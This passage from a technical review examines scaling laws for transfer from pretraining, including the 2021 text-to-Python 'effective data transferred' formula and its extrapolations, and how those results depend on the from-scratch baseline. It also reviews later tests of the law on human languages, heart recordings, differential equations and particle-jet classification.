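A saving in characters doesn't directly tell a developer what loss to expect. Hernandez and colleagues proposed a way to get from one to the other. If a formula L(N, D) describes the from-scratch networks, the fine-tuned loss is L(N, D_E), by the definition of D_E. In the low-data regime D_E is nearly equal to D_T, so D_T can replace D in Kaplan's combined law:

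L ≈ [ (N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / (k · D_F^α · N^β) ]^α_D

The exponents α_N and α_D describe how loss falls for from-scratch networks, while α and β describe transfer.

When data is scarce, the second term in the bracket is much larger than the first, so the loss is proportional to D_F raised to the power −α · α_D. With Kaplan's value of 0.103 for α_D, that exponent is −0.18 × 0.103, or about −0.019. Ten times the fine-tuning data lowers the loss by only 4%, compared with 21% for a network trained from scratch. For a network pretrained on text and code, the reduction is about 2%.

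The effect of model size is larger. In the same limit, loss is proportional to N raised to the power −0.38 × 0.103, or −0.039. In magnitude, this exponent is about half the 0.076 Kaplan found with unlimited data. This matches the slower but continuing improvement of pretrained networks in the Python runs.

Kaplan's constants were fitted to web text and counted in tokens, so they can't give real losses on Python. They can still illustrate the shape of the formula. At three characters per token, a network of 40 million parameters would have these losses:

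| Python characters | From scratch | Pretrained on text |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 7.08 | 3.79 |
| 3 million | 5.59 | 3.65 |
| 30 million | 4.42 | 3.52 |

A hundredfold increase in data lowers the from-scratch loss by 2.66 nats and the fine-tuned loss by 0.27. With the smallest dataset, increasing the network to 400 million parameters gives a fine-tuned loss of 3.45, slightly lower than the loss from the hundredfold increase in data. The from-scratch losses are less reliable than the fine-tuned ones, because they are for datasets smaller than the one on which Kaplan and colleagues found that their fit failed.

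Fine-tuning data can still be valuable despite this slow decline. The formula describes average loss over all tokens in held-out Python, and a small change in that average can hide a large change in something rarer, such as whether the model follows a particular format. The formula also applies only while D_T is much larger than D_F. Once D_F makes up a substantial part of D_E, leaving it out of the formula underestimates the benefit of adding more fine-tuning data.

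Hernandez and colleagues could not produce a version for Python, because Kaplan's combined law fitted their from-scratch runs too poorly. They thought more careful tuning would probably have produced a good fit, but that the law itself might need modifying. They therefore had no Python values for N_c, D_c, α_N and α_D, and never tested the combined formula's predictions against the measured losses.

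In another paper titled *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models from scratch on code in several programming languages, using 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion tokens. Hoffmann's sum fitted the losses with an average error of 1.03%, and a more flexible formula reduced this to 0.82%. The 2021 failure therefore did not occur because code is inherently unpredictable. Yang and colleagues fitted Hoffmann's sum to Python alone, using 60 training runs with models of up to 3.1 billion parameters.

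In the formula from Luo and colleagues, the part of the loss due to limited data falls with an exponent of 0.298. Combined with an α of 0.18, this implies that ten times the fine-tuning data would reduce that part by only about 12% and leave the rest of the loss unchanged. But both groups started at 2 billion tokens, about forty times the D_T in the worked example, so using their fits here would mean extrapolating far below their data. A complete formula for fine-tuning on Python would still need good from-scratch runs on small datasets.

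### Extrapolation to GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could often do a task when given a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. To help explain this, Hernandez and colleagues applied their formula with N set to GPT-3's size, 175 billion parameters, and D_F set to one character to approximate no fine-tuning. This gave a D_T of 3.7 × 10^8, so a model of that size pretrained on text would do as well on Python as one trained from scratch on 370 million characters of Python. With 300 characters, about the length of a few short examples, the effective data would be 2.8 times larger, because 300^0.18 is 2.8.

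For pretraining on text and code, the corresponding estimates were 4.1 billion characters and a factor of 1.7. The model starts with more effective data, so the examples add proportionally less.

Hernandez and colleagues said this estimate made it unsurprising that GPT-3 scored 10 to 15 points higher on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, when its prompt included examples. The comparison is loose because SuperGLUE measures accuracy on English questions, whereas the formula concerns loss on Python. Under Kaplan's law, 2.8 times as much data would lower the loss by about 10%. The estimate also treats examples in a prompt as equivalent to fine-tuning data, although a prompt leaves the parameters unchanged.

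The calculation extrapolates the formula by two orders of magnitude in model size and five in fine-tuning data, while the fit covered only three orders of magnitude in data. Small errors in the exponents would have a modest effect even over this distance. If α were wrong by 0.03 and the line still passed through the measured value at 300,000 characters, the estimate at one character would change by a factor of about 1.5. A more likely problem is that the power law doesn't continue that far, which no choice of exponents would correct.

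Hernandez and colleagues' measurements allow a rough check within the range of models they trained. For a network a hundredth the size of GPT-3, the formula at one character gives about 60 million characters, close to the roughly 70 million they measured for their larger models without fine-tuning. Substituting one character for zero therefore seems to give the right order of magnitude for models of that size, but this check doesn't cover models a hundred times larger.

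Two later models test the formula at the other extreme, where both the model and the fine-tuning set are large. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes Codex, a set of OpenAI models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on 159 GB of code. Starting from a pretrained GPT-3 model made training converge faster but gave no improvement over starting from scratch. At that size the formula gives a D_T of about 13 billion characters, or 8% of the fine-tuning data. Under Kaplan's law, 8% more data lowers the loss by less than 1%, so the formula is consistent with a benefit too small to notice.

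The result was different for *Code Llama* (2023), a family of models that Meta made by training Llama 2 on 500 billion more tokens, 85% of them code. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained from scratch on the same 500 billion tokens, ended with a loss that the pretrained model had reached with about 240 billion fewer tokens. D_E is therefore 500 billion tokens, D_F is about 260 billion, and the data multiplier is 1.9. At three characters per token, the 2021 formula predicts a D_T of only about 5 billion tokens, roughly a fiftieth of the observed 240 billion.

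The formula was never meant for such a large fine-tuning set, but the size of the error also points to a missing term for the amount of pretraining data. Llama 2 had already trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 300 times as much text as Hernandez and colleagues used for pretraining, and 80 billion of those tokens were code. Any effect of the amount of pretraining data is included in k. The 2021 coefficients therefore describe transfer from one particular body of text, and there is no reason to expect the same k for a model pretrained on hundreds of times more.

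### Scope and stated limitations

Hernandez and colleagues measured transfer only to Python, and say it is unclear whether other pairs of distributions would follow a power law. They chose text and Python as an example of distant distributions. English is an informal language for people, while Python is a formal language for instructing computers. The two overlap because programmers write comments, documentation and function names in English. Hernandez and colleagues expected pairs such as English and mathematics to be further apart. Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, concluded from dozens of papers that no simple universal law covers transfer between arbitrary tasks. When two tasks are very different, the details of the architecture and training settings become much more important.

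The experiment also covered only transformers predicting the next token. Fine-tuning on labelled examples or through reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, might behave differently. Developers now use both methods widely, so their absence matters more than it did in 2021. Hernandez and colleagues also did not look for ways to estimate transfer that need less computation, such as measuring how well a model learns from examples in its prompt.

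The remaining concern in "Scaling Laws for Transfer" was limited hyperparameter tuning. The researchers tried other learning rates only a handful of times, for larger models fine-tuned on small datasets, and none of those changes helped. Settings chosen for training on large amounts of text might suit a pretrained network better than one learning Python from scratch on very little data. If so, part of the saving attributed to pretraining came from a weak baseline.

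## How the result depends on the from-scratch baseline

Effective data transferred is measured against training from scratch, so it shrinks when from-scratch training improves, even if the pretrained model stays the same. In the worked example, a network of 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python matched a from-scratch network trained on about 142 million, a multiplier of about 475. If a better recipe reached every from-scratch loss with a fifth of the data, matching the fine-tuned network would take only about 28 million characters, and the multiplier would fall to about 95, which is still a large saving. With 30 million characters of fine-tuning data, where the 2021 formula gives a multiplier of about 12, the same improvement would reduce it to about 2.4.

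The new recipe may also help fine-tuning. If it reduces the data needed from scratch by a factor g, and its effect on the fine-tuned loss raises D_E by a factor h on the old from-scratch curve, the multiplier becomes

475 × h / g.

The multiplier stays at 475 only if h equals g, which is hard to achieve. Suppose the recipe makes 300,000 characters of fine-tuning data as useful as 1.5 million. Because D_T grows only as D_F^0.18, h is 5^0.18, or 1.34, and the multiplier still drops to about 127. To keep the multiplier at 475, the recipe would have to lower the from-scratch and fine-tuned losses by the same proportion, about 14% under Kaplan's law.

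If g and h are the same for every model and dataset, only the constant k changes. If they vary with model size or with the amount of data, the exponents change too.

### What the 2021 runs left untuned

Hernandez and colleagues used settings tuned for language pretraining, with a warm-up too long for their smallest datasets. They describe early stopping but no search over other ways to limit overfitting.

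Hernandez and colleagues ran a few learning-rate scans, which brought no improvement, but only on fine-tuned networks. The scans therefore don't show how much tuning would have improved the from-scratch runs. The team expected such details to matter less than the amount of fine-tuning data or the choice of pretraining data, but in later experiments they had large effects when data was scarce.

### Training well on scarce data

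Kim and colleagues trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. Their standard recipe tuned the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, but kept weight decay at the usual 0.1. With this recipe, the largest model did worse than one with 600 million parameters. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero at every update, which discourages memorisation. When they tuned it as well, the loss fell steadily with model size. The best value was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting, for the two largest.

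They also tried ensembling, which averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting points.

| Recipe | Estimated best loss | Data the standard recipe would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Tuned weight decay | 3.43 | 458 million |
| Tuned weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 1.03 billion |

The two lower losses are extrapolations to unlimited model size and, for the ensemble, unlimited members. Kim and colleagues treat them as rough estimates. Among the models they actually trained, the best single network was worth 2.09 times the data and an ensemble of five was worth 3.75 times.

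The definition of D_T compares networks of the same size, but an ensemble is larger than the fine-tuned network. Distillation solves this by using the ensemble to train a single network of the right size. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter networks generate text, then trained one new network of that size on this text and the original 200 million tokens. The new network reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for a network of the same size with tuned weight decay alone. Their fitted curves imply that the standard recipe would need roughly 2.7 times as much data to match that loss, even with the best choice of model size.

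The best settings also change with model and dataset size. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found that weight decay should rise about 2.5-fold when the model is ten times larger and fall to about a seventh when there is ten times as much data. By adjusting the settings in this way and adding ensembling, they reached a loss below 3.20 on 100 million tokens, compared with 3.35 for an earlier recipe with fixed settings. The same settings are therefore unlikely to have suited every model and dataset size in the 2021 experiment. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that batch size matters too.

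A recent comparison of two kinds of language model shows how a weak baseline can mislead. Several groups had reported that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens, do better on scarce data than ordinary models, which predict the next token. Xu and colleagues reproduced this with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens, where the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With much stronger weight decay in both, the diffusion model's loss fell to 3.48 and the ordinary model's to 3.42. Most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage had come from too little regularisation in the ordinary model.

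### Improvements that also help fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues tested some of the same techniques on the pretrained 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 by training it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. With default settings, it averaged 30.6% on three mathematics benchmarks. Smaller batches raised the average to 34.5%, four passes over the data to 35.8%, and an ensemble of eight to 40.6%. That ensemble did better than a single default run on 73 billion tokens.

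Stronger weight decay did not help the pretrained networks. If the same is true on Python, it would help only the networks trained from scratch, and the measured factor of 2.09 would reduce a multiplier of 475 to about 227. Ensembling helps both sides, so its effect on D_T depends on which side gains more. Averaging the parameters of several networks, instead of their predictions, raised the mathematics score of pretrained networks to 41.3% but gave nearly random answers with networks trained from scratch, so it would make D_T larger. These experiments measured accuracy in mathematics with billions of tokens, so they suggest which techniques might carry over to small Python datasets but don't provide values of g and h for them.

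Experiments in other fields suggest that some of the advantage of pretraining remains when the from-scratch baseline improves. In *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (2026), training a small image classifier from scratch for 100 passes through the data instead of 20 closed 39% of its accuracy gap to a pretrained version on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. On two harder datasets, it closed 32% and 15%. The gap was larger in *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026), where speech recognisers trained from scratch on 82 hours of speech ended 60 to 77 points behind their pretrained counterparts. The researchers had not tuned the learning rate for the from-scratch runs, but argued that a better training recipe would close little of such a large gap.

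### Effective data from repetition

Research on repeated data also uses the term "effective data". There it means how much fresh data the repeated tokens are worth, which is a different quantity from D_T.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared models trained for several passes over U distinct tokens with models of the same size trained for one pass over fresh tokens. They found the amount of fresh data that gives the same loss, U_eq, by the same matching that gives D_E. If D is the total number of tokens processed, including repeats, the value of a repeated token is

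η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U).

A value of 1 means that repeated tokens are as good as fresh ones, and 0 means that they are worthless. In the main experiment, the value for the second pass was between 0.87 and 1.02. Over four passes through a billion tokens, the average value of a repeated token was 0.81 for a model with 59 million parameters and 0.59 for a model with a billion. For the smaller model, the 3 billion repeated tokens were therefore worth 2.4 billion fresh ones, so the effective data was 3.4 billion tokens. D_T is zero here because there was no pretraining.

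The 2021 from-scratch runs benefited from repeated data because they continued until held-out loss stopped improving. D_F and D_E both count distinct characters. If the baseline were single-pass runs instead, D_E would be larger for the same fine-tuned model (3.4 times larger in the example from Chai and Xiong).

Two laws from 2026 extend Hoffmann's sum to this setting. Lovelace and colleagues count repeated tokens as if they were fresh, but add a penalty for overfitting:

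L = E + A / N^α + B / (U(1 + R))^β + P · R · N / U

R is the number of passes after the first, and P sets the size of the penalty. The penalty grows with model size and shrinks as distinct data increases. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70% but increased the loss when there was only one pass. Strong weight decay therefore helps a small-data baseline but could harm one with plentiful data.

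Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, consider any extra computation spent on a fixed dataset of D tokens, either by repeating it or by training on paraphrases of it. They discount the extra tokens, D′:

L = E + A / N^α + B / (D + ηD′)^β

Here η falls as D′ grows, so the contribution of the extra tokens approaches a ceiling, and further passes eventually add almost nothing. With the fitted constants for repetition and 20 distinct tokens per parameter, the ceiling is about 12 times the original dataset for a model with 40 million parameters and about 4 times for one with 600 million.

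A discount of this kind cannot describe repetition that makes a run worse, because a run whose repeats are worthless still does as well as a single pass. Chai and Xiong found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended worse than a single pass. Qin and colleagues calculated η from a fitted law and found that it falls as the number of tokens per parameter rises, whereas Chai and Xiong read η from measured curves and found that it increases. For Chai and Xiong's runs, values of η calculated from a fitted law showed no consistent trend.

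Fitted curves can also fail when there is very little data. With Hoffmann's sum, the predicted loss rises without limit as the dataset shrinks. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) proposes a formula that instead levels off at the loss of a model that has learned nothing.

### Where the growth with model size comes from

Under the 2021 law, making a network ten times larger multiplies D_T by 2.4. Nearly all of this growth comes from the fine-tuned networks. When Python is scarce, from-scratch networks of different sizes reach almost the same loss with the same amount of data. A larger pretrained network reaches a lower loss after fine-tuning, so a from-scratch network needs more data to match it.

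If the shared curve falls as D^−a and the fine-tuned loss falls as N^−s, then D_E grows as N^(s/a), so

β = s / a.

With Kaplan's value of 0.103 for a, a β of 0.38 means the fine-tuned loss falls by about 9% for each tenfold increase in model size. The exponent β therefore depends on both the fine-tuned and the from-scratch runs. If the from-scratch loss fell faster with data, the same fine-tuned results would give a smaller β.

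*Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026) reports a similar flat region in particle physics, for networks that classify sprays of particles from collisions. Once a network was large enough to overfit its dataset, adding parameters no longer reduced its best loss. Part of this flatness may come from the training recipe. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, a tenfold increase in size improved the loss by less than 0.1 nats under the standard recipe. With tuned weight decay, their fitted curve falls by about 0.3 nats between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters, roughly the same improvement as doubling the data. Under the 2021 law, the same change in size increases D_E by a similar factor, 2.3.

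If tuning had this effect on Python and did not improve the fine-tuned runs, most of the growth of D_T with N would disappear over that range. This extrapolates far from web text, and β could fall by much less if the fine-tuned runs also improved. Results from Xu and colleagues also suggest that larger networks benefit more from a better recipe. When they added a second training objective, predicting the next token from partly masked text, the loss fell by about 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters and about 0.03 in their two largest models.

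### Same size or best size

The same-size rule isolates what pretraining contributed to a particular network. A developer without a pretrained model can choose whatever from-scratch model works best, so the relevant D_E for them is the smallest amount of data with which a from-scratch network of any size matches the fine-tuned loss. This value is never larger than the same-size D_E.

Kaplan's combined law gives an idea of the difference, using its web-text constants, three characters per token, and the assumption that a larger network never does worse:

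| Fine-tuned network | Same-size D_E | Best-size D_E |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million parameters, 300,000 characters | 142 million | 129 million |
| 1 million parameters, 3 million characters | 56 million | 35 million |

For the larger network, the two rules nearly agree, because most of its loss comes from a shortage of data. The smaller network is also limited by its parameter count, so a larger from-scratch network can match it with much less Python than a from-scratch network of the same size would need. The rules can also disagree for very large networks that overfit, as with the standard recipe at 1.4 billion parameters, because a smaller from-scratch network would then be the stronger baseline.

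Kim and colleagues calculate data savings against a best-size baseline, so their factors can't be applied directly to a multiplier that compares networks of the same size. Mandal and colleagues also combine several networks. Their best ensemble, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a reference curve from the nanochat codebase at about 12.9 times as much data. If the Python baseline improved by the same factor, a multiplier of 475 would fall to about 37, but it would no longer compare networks of the same size.

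Pretraining's advantage can disappear when the from-scratch model is allowed a different architecture. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) compared large pretrained models for genomics, satellite imaging and time series with simpler networks trained only on the target data. The simpler networks, when carefully chosen and tuned, matched or beat the pretrained models. Pretraining may still have helped those models, because the same architectures might have done worse from scratch, but the comparison shows that a positive same-size D_T is not enough to justify using a pretrained model.

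### What to report

A defensible baseline would tune the pretrained and from-scratch networks equally thoroughly. This means searching over the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of passes through the data for every model and dataset size. Kim and colleagues accepted settings only when moving the learning rate, weight decay or number of passes one step up or down did not improve the loss. When they instead kept their smallest model's best weight decay, larger models no longer improved consistently.

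The report would then include:

- the ranges searched and the settings chosen on each side;
- the number of distinct tokens and the number of passes over them;
- measured from-scratch losses on both sides of the match, so that D_E does not rest on extrapolation;
- D_E under both the same-size and best-size rules;
- results with and without ensembling or distillation, applied to both sides;
- the variation between random seeds.

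Measuring only the variation between seeds would greatly understate the uncertainty. For one of Kim and colleagues' 300-million-parameter models, the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.008 nats, equivalent to changing the amount of data by roughly 2%. Tuning the weight decay changed the data requirement by a factor of two.

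## Tests of the law in other languages, medicine and physics

Testing the 2021 law outside Python means repeating the original comparison between pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch, across several model sizes and amounts of target data. Researchers have made full or partial comparisons for human languages, heart recordings, differential equations and particle collisions. In most of them, pretraining helped larger models more, as the law predicts. The heart study is the exception, and it is also the only one with a published fit of the law's formula.

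### From English to German, Spanish and Chinese

Christina Kim ran the closest replication in 2021, in OpenAI's Scholars programme. Kim pretrained six transformers, with 3.3 million to 124 million parameters, on 26 billion tokens of English web text, then fine-tuned them on German, Spanish or Chinese. The fine-tuning sets ranged in size over six orders of magnitude. For comparison, Kim also trained transformers of the same sizes from scratch on each language.

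For a model with 16 million parameters fine-tuned on 8,000 tokens of the new language, pretraining on English saved the most data in German, then Spanish, then Chinese, with Spanish only slightly ahead of Chinese. But pretraining kept helping up to about 100 million tokens of Spanish and only about 10 million of Chinese. In all three languages, the data multiplier rose with model size and fell as the fine-tuning set grew. In the notation of the 2021 law, β is positive and α is below 1. Christina Kim published curves without fitted exponents, so the experiment supports the direction of both effects but does not settle their size.

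The stopping rule makes the results for large datasets hard to interpret. Runs ended when they began to overfit or after 15 million tokens, whichever came first. If that figure is right, a network given 100 million tokens was never trained on most of them, and its loss is a poor guide to what it could have learned. The figure may be a mistake, though, because 15 million tokens would be only 29 updates at the batch size used for pretraining, and the learning rate was meant to warm up over 300 updates.

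The order of the three languages matches their distance from English. German is a close relative of English, Spanish is a more distant one that shares its alphabet, and Chinese is unrelated and uses a different script. But the languages also differed in how well the tokeniser suited them. All the models used GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which its developers built for English. It often splits one Chinese character into two or three pieces, many of which hardly ever occur in English text, so a pretrained network starts on Chinese with partly untrained embeddings. The same number of tokens also covers a different amount of text in each language, so comparing D_T between them is unsafe. The type of writing differed too, because the Chinese text came from a question-and-answer collection and the rest from a general web crawl.

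### Counting transfer in bytes

Training on raw bytes removes the tokeniser. De Souza, Almeida and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring Cross-lingual Transfer in Bytes*, with transformers of 65 million parameters. They pretrained one model each on English, Russian and Chinese, using about 6 billion bytes, and fine-tuned them on ten languages. With 6 million bytes of the target language, D_T ranged from 26 to 175 million bytes, a multiplier of about 5 to 30.

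The source language mattered less than de Souza and colleagues expected. Pretraining on English saved 77 million bytes of Finnish, compared with 51 million for Russian and 50 million for Chinese, although none of the three is related to Finnish. They argue that if most of what a model learns were specific to one language, transfer between unrelated languages would be close to zero, and they conclude that part of the benefit comes from knowledge that is independent of language. Relatedness still matters. When they added a model pretrained on Portuguese, it saved 164 million bytes of Spanish, compared with 121 million for English, 68 million for Russian and 50 million for Chinese.

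Some of the similarity between source languages probably comes from how D_E was calculated, by interpolating along straight lines between widely spaced dataset sizes. Of the 27 main values, 12 fall between 47 and 52 million bytes. In Finnish, reducing perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) from 3.98 to 3.80 adds only about 1 million bytes to D_T, but going from 3.80 to 3.57 adds 26 million. Straight-line interpolation produces a jump like this when a steep segment of the curve meets a shallow one at a measured point. Quite different losses just above that point then all give nearly the same D_E.

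Fine-tuning lasted ten passes over the data, except on the largest set. At the batch size used, ten passes over 6 million bytes is only about 115 updates. If the networks trained from scratch had the same limit, those with more data also got more updates, so D_T partly measures how long a network needs to train. Byte counts are also not directly comparable across scripts, because an English letter takes one byte, a Russian letter two and a Chinese character usually three.

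Because they used a single model size, de Souza and colleagues could not estimate β. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) studied larger language models in *ATLAS*, examining when it is better to train a model for one language from scratch than to fine-tune a multilingual one. For models with 2 billion parameters, the fine-tuned version was better at first, but the from-scratch version overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The computation at which this happened grew with model size N as N^1.65. Training computation is roughly proportional to N times the number of tokens, so the number of tokens at which it happens grows as N^0.65, and a model ten times larger benefits from pretraining for about 4.5 times as many tokens.

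The 2021 law has no crossover, because its D_T is always positive, but it does imply something similar. Setting D_T / D_F to a fixed value and solving for D_F gives

D_F ∝ N^(β/(1−α)) = N^0.46.

For a model ten times larger, the multiplier therefore falls to a given value, such as 2, at about 2.9 times as much data. The two exponents describe different points on the curve and need not be equal, but both mean that larger models keep benefiting from pretraining at larger amounts of data. The multilingual models had already trained on these languages, with 5% of their data in English and 1.4% in each of the others, so their advantage includes the effect of that direct training as well as transfer.

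### Heart recordings and exponents above 1

An electrocardiogram is a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Li and colleagues pretrained transformers to recognise six abnormalities in 2.3 million such recordings, and fine-tuned them on six other tasks. They fitted the 2021 formula to each task separately. They report four of the data exponents, which the table compares with the one for Python.

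| Task | Data exponent | Change in D_T with ten times the data | Change in D_T / D_F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmias (CSN) | 2.59 | × 389 | × 39 |
| Heart rhythm (PTB-XL) | 1.85 | × 71 | × 7.1 |
| Arrhythmias and other abnormalities (CPSC2018) | 1.78 | × 60 | × 6.0 |
| Structural heart disease (EchoNext) | 0.42 | × 2.6 | × 0.26 |
| Python, after pretraining on text | 0.18 | × 1.5 | × 0.15 |

The multiplier falls as data grows if the exponent is below 1, as it was for Python, and rises if the exponent is above 1. In the second case, pretraining becomes proportionally more valuable as labelled data increases.

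The steep exponents can only describe short stretches of each curve, because the from-scratch curves end where the data ends and no measured D_E can exceed the size of the training set. The CPSC2018 training set has about 5,500 recordings. If pretraining saved 100 recordings when fine-tuning on 100, an exponent of 1.78 would mean that it saved about 6,000 when fine-tuning on 1,000, more than the whole training set. On CSN, if pretraining saved 1,000 recordings when fine-tuning on 1,000, it would save 389,000 when fine-tuning on 10,000, about eleven times the size of the training set.

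They may also reflect the subtraction in D_T = D_E − D_F. Suppose the multiplier is 1.05 at 100 recordings and 1.5 at 1,000. D_T then rises from 5 to 500, giving an exponent of 2, even though pretraining adds the equivalent of at most half the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues fitted their formula where D_T was usually much larger than D_F, so the subtraction made little difference. When D_T is small compared with D_F, small changes in the multiplier greatly change the exponent of D_T, so D_E is a better quantity to fit.

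An exponent above 1 can have a real cause. D_E grows faster than D_F if the fine-tuned loss falls faster with data than the from-scratch loss. It also does so if the from-scratch loss levels off above the lowest loss fine-tuning can reach, because the from-scratch data needed to match the fine-tuned loss then grows without limit as the fine-tuned loss approaches the from-scratch plateau. One would need the multipliers themselves to distinguish these causes from an artefact of subtraction.

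The fitting procedure adds to the doubt. Li and colleagues smoothed the loss curves, drew pairs of D_F and D_T from them at random, and fitted the exponents by ordinary least squares. Drawing more points from a smoothed curve adds no information beyond the original runs, but it can make the fit look more certain than it is. If they fitted logarithms, as is usual for a power law, they had to leave out any points where D_T was zero or negative. Where pretraining stops helping at larger D_F, this makes the data exponent too high. The paper gives no error bars or measure of fit for the transfer law.

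More surprisingly, the size exponent was negative on all six tasks, meaning that smaller pretrained models saved relatively more data than larger ones. The paper does not give the exponent values, so the effect could be strong or barely distinguishable from zero.

Poorer pretraining in the larger models is an unlikely explanation. In a separate test, Li and colleagues froze the same family of supervised transformers and trained only a linear classifier on top, and the largest models had a lower loss than the smallest on ten of eleven tasks. The cause is more likely to be in the from-scratch runs or the fine-tuning. Li and colleagues note that fine-tuning large heart models is sensitive to the learning rate and to which layers are frozen, and they used linear classifiers in their main experiments partly to avoid searching for good settings. A size exponent measured by full fine-tuning still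 depends on those settings. If they were unsuitable for the large models, those models' savings would look too small.

The same paper also compares pretrained and from-scratch models when all the labelled data is available. These networks differ in size and architecture, so the scores indicate what a user could obtain in practice but don't measure D_T. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients. On CPSC2018, the best pretrained model scored 0.969 and the best from-scratch model 0.962. For heart rhythm on PTB-XL the scores were 0.967 and 0.962, and for structural heart disease they were 0.819 and 0.794. The tasks with the steepest data exponents had the smallest gaps. A small gap can still correspond to a lot of data where the curve is nearly flat, but these scores give no sign that the multiplier keeps growing.

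### Differential equations

Simulated physics allows a cleaner test, because researchers can generate as much data as they need and control how far the target is from the pretraining data. In *Towards Foundation Models for Scientific Machine Learning*, Subramanian, Bhimji and colleagues (2023) trained networks to solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat or concentration vary in space. Each network takes an equation's coefficients and a map of its sources, and must output the solution a conventional solver would give. The networks were Fourier neural operators, which process spatial patterns as combinations of waves, in four sizes from 64,000 to 256 million parameters.

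They pretrained on 32,768 solved examples. For the Poisson equation, which here described diffusion, the pretraining examples had diffusion up to five times stronger in one direction than in the other. In the main target set, it was five to ten times stronger. Reaching an error of 0.01 took about 64 target examples after pretraining and about 8,000 from scratch, so D_T was nearly 8,000 and the multiplier around 125. They tuned the settings for each experiment both with pretraining and from scratch, which makes this baseline more convincing than those in the language studies.

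The advantage of pretraining shrank as the target set approached the size of the pretraining set, where pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch reached similar errors. The multiplier therefore fell towards 1, as it does with Python. When the target examples came from the same range as the pretraining examples, the pretrained network was accurate before fine-tuning, which hardly changed its error. This resembles the limiting case where the pretraining and target data are identical and α is 0. When diffusion was ten to twenty times stronger in one direction and target data was scarce, the pretrained networks had fairly high errors but still did better than networks trained from scratch.

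Fine-tuning also gained more from extra parameters than training from scratch did. The smallest networks could not get below an error of 0.01 with either method because they were too small to represent the solutions. The error after fine-tuning kept falling up to the largest size. Subramanian and colleagues fitted no exponents and mainly compared error across sizes at a given amount of data. Their results therefore support a benefit that grows with network size, but do not show how quickly the saving in data grows.

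### Particle collisions

In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) studied the classification of jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. They used transformers of twelve sizes, from about 3,000 to 10.5 million parameters, and four pretraining sets. The simplest set contained only jets from ordinary quarks and gluons. The other three added jets from the decay of hypothetical heavy particles, which look more like the jets in the target task. They trained each model size on the target data after each type of pretraining and from scratch, with five random seeds per combination, for a total of 300 runs.

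Pretraining on the richer sets reduced the loss at every size, and by more for larger models. Uslu and colleagues report only the loss and do not calculate D_E or D_T, so the experiment has no size exponent to compare with 0.38. One could estimate the data saved from their training curves by finding how many jets a from-scratch run had processed when it reached the fine-tuned loss. But each run passed through the data once, so this baseline would lack the repeated passes and early stopping used in the Python experiment.

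Instead they measured how best to divide computation on the target task between a larger model and more data. Without pretraining, the best use of ten times the computation was a model about 3.3 times larger, trained on 3 times as many jets. After pretraining on the richest set, the best use of the same increase was a model 1.7 times larger, trained on 6 times as many jets. Pretraining on quark and gluon jets alone had almost no effect on the best division, at least by their main method.

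The 2021 law would suggest the reverse. If the number of passes is fixed, computation is proportional to N × D_F. Doubling the model and halving the data then multiplies D_T by 2^0.38 × 2^−0.18, or about 1.15, so the law always favours the larger model. However, the law covers fine-tuning sets that are small relative to the model, whereas each jet classifier trained on up to 77 million jets in the target task, three times as many as in pretraining.

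The exponents behind these figures are also less certain than their stated uncertainties suggest. For pretraining on quark and gluon jets, the main method gave a model-size exponent of 0.526 and a second method gave 0.425. The stated uncertainties, 0.004 and 0.002, are far too small to account for the difference. They come from resampling the test jets, so they leave out most of the error from the choice of method. The second method fitted poorly, as Uslu and colleagues acknowledge, but both methods indicate that the richer pretraining sets shift the balance strongly towards data.

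### Why the signs differ

The table compares these experiments with the original one. It leaves out studies without a from-scratch baseline, such as *Scaling Laws for the Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-trained Image Classifiers* (Prato, Guiroy and colleagues, 2021), which varied the amount of pretraining data.

| Domain | Training objective | With a larger model | With more fine-tuning data | Range tested |
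|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to Python | Next token | D_T rises (0.38) | D_T rises (0.18), multiplier falls | Four orders of magnitude in N, three in D_F |
| English to German, Spanish and Chinese | Next token | Multiplier rises, no exponent | Multiplier falls, no exponent | 3.3 to 124 million parameters, six orders of magnitude in D_F |
| Between languages, in bytes | Next byte | Not tested | No exponent | 65 million parameters, 6 million to 6 billion bytes |
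| Many languages to one | Language modelling | Benefit lasts for more tokens | Benefit eventually ends | Several sizes, with token counts for 2 billion parameters |
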